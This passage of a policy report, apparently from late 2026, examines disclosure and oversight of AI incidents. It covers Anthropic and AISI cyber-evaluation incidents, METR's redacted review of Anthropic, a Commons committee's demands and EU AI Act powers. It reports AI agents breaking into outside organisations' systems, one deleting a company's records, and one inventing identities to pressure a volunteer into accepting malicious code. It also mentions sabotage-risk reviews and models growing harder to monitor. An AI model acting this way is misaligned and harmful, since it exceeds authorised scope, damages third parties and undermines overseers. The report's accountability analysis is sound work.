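### Anthropic's first and second accounts

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests and stopped all of them that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. It sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and made the incidents public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

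The victims were notified three days after Anthropic found the incidents, and the public learned of them after six days. The earliest intrusions dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic named the released models involved and described what each had done, but withheld the victims' names. Its July account mentions notices to the victims, its testing partner and a software registry, but none to a government.

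That account was incomplete. Anthropic had arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It published the fourth incident on 9 September.

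Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. In September it judged that the models had been reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. It also disclosed that one model had deleted a company's records. The July account of that incident had mentioned stolen credentials and database access, but no deletion.

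METR's involvement had improved the disclosure before METR published anything, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing files for METR. Their agreement gave METR an initial eight weeks, access to a wide range of transcripts, and interviews with employees who could share confidential information.

### AISI's incident, and who watches the tester

AISI had its own incident while testing seven models' hacking skills. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour AISI had stopped the tests and isolated the machines involved. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that day, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised AISI's technical report.

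AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the discovery and ten days after the behaviour began. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 actions outside their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI notified GitHub, the platform where this happened, and contacted others affected before publishing.

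AISI acknowledged its own mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. There was no system to monitor the tests as they ran, and AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly. Within a week, the public knew which models AISI had tested, what the models had done and what AISI had got wrong. By contrast, ministers had refused even to say whether AISI had tested Grok.

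AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October it reported that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of its work (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). On 23 October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

AISI wrote all of these accounts itself. The NCSC is also part of the government, and because it helped with the repairs, it would partly be judging its own work in any review. AISI said in August that it planned an independent review by METR and was still settling the scope. It is unclear whether that review has taken place.

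*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that Anthropic analysed the incident separately, which provided another check. Their interests are somewhat opposed, since AISI looks better if the fault lay in the model and Anthropic if it lay in the test. But each also wants to stay on good terms with the other, so neither is an ideal judge.

Narayan told Parliament about the summer's incidents in a written statement on 7 September, almost five weeks after AISI published its results, though MPs are usually away in August. He said that the incidents had all arisen in testing or development, and that AISI had stopped the relevant activity, investigated and published the results. He said AISI was now strengthening its security. He also pointed to £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

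Narayan wrote in the statement that existing best practice, as advised by the NCSC, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". One of the incidents was AISI's, so a government body had apparently lacked precautions that the government recommends. Narayan did not draw that conclusion or explain how it had happened. He also left out the number of actions, the names of the models and the planned METR review. MPs could find these details in AISI's report, but because the statement was written, they could not question him immediately.

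### When the clock starts and what counts

The dates show where a reporting duty would have made a difference.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation running the agent found it | When those affected heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it reached | 30 July |
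| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before 4 August, for GitHub | 4 August |

Except in AISI's case, the longest delay came before anyone noticed the incident. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of a problem. The EU's code of practice, for example, allows five days from awareness for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A five-day rule in Australia would have got the Medicare notice to Services Australia by 17 August, 24 days earlier, but it would not have shortened the roughly eight weeks in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

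If the reporting deadline depends on when a developer becomes aware of an incident, the developer can put off reporting by not looking for one. To prevent this, lawmakers could also require developers to monitor their agents, or to review the logs of risky tests within a set time. They would also need to define awareness. OpenAI waited until it could give a full account, and a rule that started the reporting period at the end of an investigation would have allowed that.

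The definition of an incident is harder to settle. If only serious harm counts, authorities will miss warnings. The takeover of the German wiki was not clearly a security breach and caused no measurable harm, and The Next Web points out that it does not fit neatly into any of the EU code's categories. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a watchdog group made a similar complaint about American transparency laws. A test based on harm might also have missed AISI's incident, because a volunteer happened to be careful.

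Too broad a definition of a reportable incident would give the authorities more reports than they could handle. In Anthropic's wider search, an automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and only the four known incidents proved serious. A workable reporting duty might cover any unauthorised action against an outside person or system, whether or not it succeeded, and leave misbehaviour inside a sealed test to periodic summaries. In October the British government said it would look at how companies could identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents, as part of its work on a cybersecurity bill (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). It has not yet worked out the details.

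### Who hears first, and when the public hears

The organisation whose system an agent has entered needs to know first, because it may have a vulnerability to fix. Its government may need to know almost as soon, particularly if the same agent has tried to enter several systems. The Australian government said that three others might be affected. A company that discovers a breach abroad should already know whom to tell, so each government would need a named contact who is on duty even at weekends.

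There is a good case for keeping this first notice confidential. Services Australia was still securing its portal four days after OpenAI's email, and an announcement that week might have attracted other intruders. First accounts are also unreliable. Anthropic had to revise its own within six weeks. If a developer had to publish everything immediately, it would have a reason to wait until it was sure before telling anyone, and the victim would lose time.

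But a private notice can easily become the only one. A developer that has told the authorities can say it has done its duty, and the authorities may have their own reasons to keep quiet. In Canberra, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. A senator had to request the documents that showed the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. In Britain, an MP who asked about a confidential notice would probably get the answer Narayan gave about Grok.

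A law could give developers five days from discovery to notify the victim and its government, and require a public summary within another 30 days unless the authority gave a parliamentary committee a reason for delay. Under such a law, Australians would have learned of the Medicare breach by 16 September, only eight days sooner than they did, but Services Australia would have had 30 days instead of 14 to secure the portal before the news broke.

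## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the evidence the public could not see

While METR was reviewing Anthropic's testing incidents, it also studied how much AI had sped up the company's research. Those who oversee AI developers need to know the size of that speedup, because a company that builds models faster leaves less time to test each one. METR published its conclusions on 5 November 2026, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Three weeks later, a Commons committee asked Anthropic for the missing material.

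### Who METR is and what it could see

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It took its present name in December 2023, as it split from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. METR works with AISI, gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has no legal powers, so it sees only what a company agrees to show it.

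METR's team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and METR used most of them to analyse the data.

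The data covered models that Anthropic had never released. An outsider who watched only product launches would not have known these models existed, but METR could place them on a timeline by the date each became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to use the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR still got more access than it had expected.

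On 15 October, two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". If that phrase covers this assessment, it overstates METR's access, because most employees could use the unreleased models, while METR worked from records and interviews. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also lists the lack of unrestricted access to internal systems among the study's limitations.

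### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as repairing a program until it passes a test, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The finding may not apply to more open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

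Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Range that would not have surprised METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |
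| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

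Someone who saw only these benchmark results could reasonably choose 1.4 instead of 2. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, which limits how far readers can check the main finding. Some of the METR team disagreed with that finding, and readers cannot fully judge whose case was stronger.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest. In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the computers to run it, so the company as a whole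 speeds up much less.

Others soon drew large conclusions from the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, could be less than a year away. AP (2026) summarised the finding for a general audience, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But some of the evidence needed to judge how reliable the estimate is remains missing.

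### The private and public versions of the August risk report

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's own account of the dangers its models pose. The report was published on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR was also able to read a private version.

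According to Brinsa, who quotes both versions, Anthropic acknowledged in the public one that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Anthropic had chosen the factor of 2 itself. Its safety framework refers to "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

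In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold", which appears to be that doubling.

Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since its best guess was below the threshold of 2. But one indicator was at 1.97, and the uncertainty was so large that nobody could be sure which side of the threshold the company was on. Anthropic acknowledged this privately but left it out of its public report, so readers did not learn that the company had been less certain than it sounded until METR's review 12 weeks later.

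Anthropic had the right to remove that comparison from METR's review but apparently left it in, which counts in its favour. The episode is also good evidence that an evaluator with access to private documents can correct a company's public account, at least when the company allows the correction to be published.

### The redaction terms

METR set out the terms at the top of both reports it published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR linked these terms to an account of its approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October.

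METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential details that could help its competitors move faster.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that the table or the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Even so, METR's account of its redactions is more useful than the bare asterisks in the Intelligence and Security Committee's report on Huawei.

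Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which could include an embarrassing staff survey as well as a valuable training method. Its stated reason for redacting was much narrower, and readers have to take its word that it removed only material that could help competitors. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

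### How the terms and verdicts changed

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report on 28 October 2025. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, meaning that they might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, followed by more private evidence in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. METR thought this process was closer to the outside scrutiny it wanted, but acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

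In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers the redactions Anthropic made for the public version. METR judged that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

METR (2026) was harsher in May, when it did not think the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

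The May review also exposed a gap in the redaction process, since a company can keep evidence from the public by leaving it out of its report instead of redacting it. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence, such as internal tests and the staff survey, which it only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

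According to its publications list, METR published a review on 20 October of another part of the August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In that report Anthropic had raised its estimate of the resulting catastrophic risk from very low to low.

In the two sabotage reviews, Anthropic had cut passages from its own reports, and METR could compare the public and private versions. By November, Anthropic had also cut passages from METR's report on research speed, and no outsider except METR had the full text to compare with the public one.

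Access does not appear to have made METR timid. It rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May and questioned the company's account of its own threshold in November. Anthropic kept working with METR, which is modest evidence against the fear among AISI and British ministers that they could lose access if they criticize developers.

The terms at the top of the November reports do not mention any right for Anthropic to block publication altogether. A company with that right could hide an unfavourable verdict as well as the evidence for it.

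An earlier METR study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI seems to have lost less to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference in November. The four-company study was about whether AI agents inside a company could slip out of its control, while explaining why research has sped up comes close to explaining how to speed it up.

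### The argument over publishing evidence

Six weeks before METR's November reports, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much evidence as possible. She was writing in a personal capacity and was not responding to Anthropic's redactions. She argued that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to work like auditors, who check claims against settled standards, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She therefore thought outside investigators should act more like scientists, who form hypotheses, gather evidence and show it to others.

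Cotra accepted that readers must generally trust an evaluator not to lie, but she thought they should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Scientists outside the industry could also bring different priorities, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from faster progress.

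She also wanted AI companies to learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mostly from what they publish. She recognised that evaluators could not publish everything and would have to negotiate some redactions. METR had not shared the prompts or code from its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, but she thought a careful reader of its report could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

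In its October announcement, Anthropic noted that it had signed the White House Accord. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Its answer was to give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". It wanted evaluators to be expert and independent, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it.

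Three weeks after that announcement, readers got METR's conclusions but less than half of the evidence it had found most informative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

McCandlish's argument is partly persuasive, and Cotra's case for learning between companies does not fully answer it. She wanted companies to copy one another's safety methods, such as ways to monitor AI agents. If competitors instead copied Anthropic's ways of speeding up research, the whole industry would move faster, which many people worried about AI want to prevent. But keeping the methods secret also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered, because the redactions would look the same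 either way.

The argument is also weaker for some evidence than for others. A description of how Anthropic trains a model could help a competitor, but a bare figure such as 1.97 would probably help very little, and Anthropic let METR publish that one. If the removed evidence includes similar results, a second evaluator could identify them and ask Anthropic to release them.

When an evaluator has deep access, the public can learn that a competent outsider examined private data and reached a certain conclusion. The evaluator can also find differences between what a company believes and what it publishes, as happened with the August risk report. But the public cannot tell whether another expert would have read the same evidence differently, which is a serious weakness when the evaluator's own team disagreed.

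Publishing the evidence would let other experts redo the analysis and test METR's assumptions. But they would still depend on the company for the raw data, and they could not tell whether it had withheld something important. An evaluator working inside the company is more likely to notice a missing record. Readers who have METR's conclusions without most of the evidence must rely mainly on METR's reputation.

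### The committee's letters to Anthropic

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. He asked for the complete METR report by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. The committee had published its own report on AI safety earlier that month.

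Three days later Byrne raised the redactions with Prime Minister Burnham at the Liaison Committee. According to Byrne's transcript, he said the missing evidence was about how Anthropic uses AI "to keep AI safe", although METR had studied how AI speeds up research. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly with leading companies, including Anthropic, but did not say whether he had discussed the redactions. He had just proposed four principles for AI, including that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. METR had been doing much the same at Anthropic, so the redactions were an early test of how much the public would learn from such checks.

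Anthropic refused Byrne's request on the day of the deadline. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) said the company could not provide the full report or the omitted passages because the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions and did not address them individually. He acknowledged that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

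White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. This gives the public a little more reason to believe them, since the company has seen all the evidence. But Anthropic has mixed incentives, because a reputation for rapid progress may attract regulators as well as investors and customers.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for the report again, this time in confidence, by 11 December. He recognised that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show the material to a parliamentary committee in private. He added that White's explanation reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

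### What a select committee can demand

The standing orders of the House of Commons let select committees send for "persons, papers and records". This power covers private companies as well as government bodies, but committees usually start with a request. The committee invited Anthropic and three other companies to its October hearing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026), and they came. Byrne's letters about the METR report were also requests. If Anthropic refused again, the committee could issue a formal order.

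The committee cannot punish anyone who ignores an order. It can report the matter to the House, which can find the person in contempt of Parliament, but the main consequence is embarrassment. The Commons last fined someone in 1666. In 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to give evidence to a committee, and a few months later he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser.

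The power is even weaker against a foreign company such as Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, because a committee cannot enforce an order on people or papers outside the United Kingdom. The committee could summon White while White was in Britain, but the full report may be only in California. METR presumably has a copy, but METR is also in California and agreed to let Anthropic decide which private information METR could publish.

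A Commons committee faced this problem with Facebook in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, repeatedly declined to appear before it. The committee obtained internal Facebook documents only because an American businessman who had them was visiting London. The Serjeant at Arms, the official who carries out the House's orders, delivered a demand for the papers, and the businessman handed them over.

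Byrne could properly offer confidentiality, because select committees can hear evidence in private and choose not to publish documents they receive. A member who leaked them could be in contempt. But the committee decides what to publish, and it can change its mind. In the Facebook case, a committee published many of the documents even though a California court had sealed them, which may worry Anthropic's lawyers. That committee had never promised to keep them secret, though, and Byrne was offering to make that promise.

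MPs would also need help interpreting the evidence. A committee can appoint specialist advisers, but most experts in this field have ties to AI companies or to METR. AISI has the technical staff and already handles Anthropic's confidential information, so it could read the full report and tell the committee whether the unpublished evidence supports METR's estimate. It is unclear whether AISI has seen the full report.

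White's reason for refusing the first request is weaker against the second, because MPs who read the report in private would not reveal it to Anthropic's competitors. The company could still object that the report might leak or that other countries' parliaments might ask for the same access. But it has already shown the evidence to METR, so it would have to explain why it could not trust a parliamentary committee with it on similar terms.

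## The European Union: confidential reports to a regulator with power to fine

Liam Byrne's committee has so far asked, but not ordered, Anthropic to hand over METR's full report. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from any company that offers a powerful AI model in the EU, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. Its AI Office does this work and also receives confidential safety reports on the most capable models from companies that have signed the EU's code of practice. The public sees at most a summary of these reports.

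### Which models the rules cover

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets rules for general-purpose models and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". This is a risk of widespread harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that is specific to the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The Commission can also add a model that falls below this threshold, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

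Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, which includes trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the models from theft and tampering. For models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to postpone rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The amendments did not change these four duties, according to *Article 55*, a page that tracks the legal text. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December. The AI Office enforces the Act's bans when a company builds a product on its own model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency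 requirements* (2026). Grok is such a product, so an MEP with Anneliese Dodds's complaint about its images would at least know to ask the AI Office.

### One model under the code of practice

The four duties are broad, and a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote its safety chapter, which was published in July 2025 (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Suppose an American company that has signed the code wants to launch a new model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027.

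The company first needs a safety framework, its written account of how it identifies and limits severe risks. The framework must define levels of risk and state which ones the company would accept and what it would do on reaching each one. It must cover at least chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must finalise it by 15 February, two weeks before the launch, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

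The company then tests the model and brings in qualified outside evaluators. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is understandable because there are few evaluators, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

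By launch day the company must give the AI Office a model report. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. It also includes any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report by launch day and the full one up to 15 business days later, in this case by 22 March.

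The company may redact the AI Office's copy of its report only where national security law requires it. If CAISI has run its classified hacking tests on an American model, the results may be missing from that copy.

The AI Office does not approve the launch, and it may still be reading the report when customers start using the model. Its position is almost the reverse of AISI's, because it can order a fix but, under the code, gets the main evidence around the day of release.

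Now suppose that on 10 May the company discovers that its model has broken into a Dutch hospital's network. The code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
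| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company would have until 15 May to submit its first report, or until 12 May if the break-in had also permanently disabled the hospital. It would then send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

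These deadlines come from the code, so a company that has not signed it must meet only the Act's vaguer requirement to report "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also considers it essential for companies to track relevant information before anything goes wrong.

### What reaches the public

The code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company makes the initial judgement about what is necessary, and it can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

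| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the code requires the company to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text | A summary, if necessary |
| Model report | The full text, apart from national security redactions | A summary of the results and safeguards, if necessary |
| Outside evaluations | Available reports, subject to confidentiality agreements | Whatever the summary includes |
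| Incident reports | First report, updates and final report | Nothing |

A regulator with the full text can compare it with the summary, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The AI Office could make the same comparison for every signatory's reports without needing an invitation.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Europeans could see from such a list which models the strictest rules cover, but not what anyone had found in them. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined to comment in September when a journalist asked which versions of the models were available in the EU. Customers can find much of that information on the companies' own websites.

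### Who signed, and what the others must do

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not on the list.

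A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Under Article 55(2), it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

Companies that sign the code may use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, which is easier than devising their own method, but the Commission can still find that they broke the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit when it says that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply (CSET). Article 55(2), which the German firm DATUREX reproduces, gives that presumption for following formal European standards, not for signing the code.

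### The AI Office's powers

The Act gives its powers over these models to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts |
| 93 | Require a company to comply or reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

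The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, ignoring a demand, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. AISI has no comparable power to penalise a company for refusing access.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. It can have the same access as the company's employees, and more. It can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, because the logs might reveal what they suspect. Testers who rely on a company's voluntary cooperation are in a poor position to object to such logging.

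In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if it has provisionally found that the company broke the Act. This is the closest the system comes to a power to block a launch. In an ordinary case, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can then see the evidence against it.

### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. They may ask only for strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Article does not stop them from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings. The Commission can also share confidential material with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement.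 AISI might not qualify, since it is not a regulator.

The Commission can override a company's claims that information is secret. Once it has opened a formal case, it can make the company justify its claims for each document, supply a version with the secrets removed and briefly describe each removal. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may assume the document contains no secrets. The Commission can also publish information over a company's objection if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure and gives at least a week's notice. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, Anthropic decided what to redact.

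These rules are among the best answers to excessive secrecy in any of the schemes so far, but they allow the Commission to publish without requiring it to. The Commission does not have to announce that it has opened a case, or publish its reasons for closing one.

### What the Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered protection against theft, outside evaluators' access, and what companies did with safety recommendations from outsiders. She would not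 say which developers had received the questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The question about recommendations could help hold companies to account. If a company had ignored AISI's request for a fix, the AI Office might learn this from a truthful answer, whereas British MPs cannot find it out.

The Office then turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had attacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents about the attacks, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder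 to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission had not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, any order to change or withdraw a model, or any fine for a developer.

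The spokesperson's reply confirmed the names of two companies under scrutiny, what the Commission had done and what stage it had reached, without revealing any technical detail. MPs who asked Narayan about Grok were told much less. The Commission can be more open because companies have to answer its questions even if they dislike the publicity.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

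OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes unreleased prototypes. The incidents all happened during tests or internal work, so some lawyers think they fall outside the Act.

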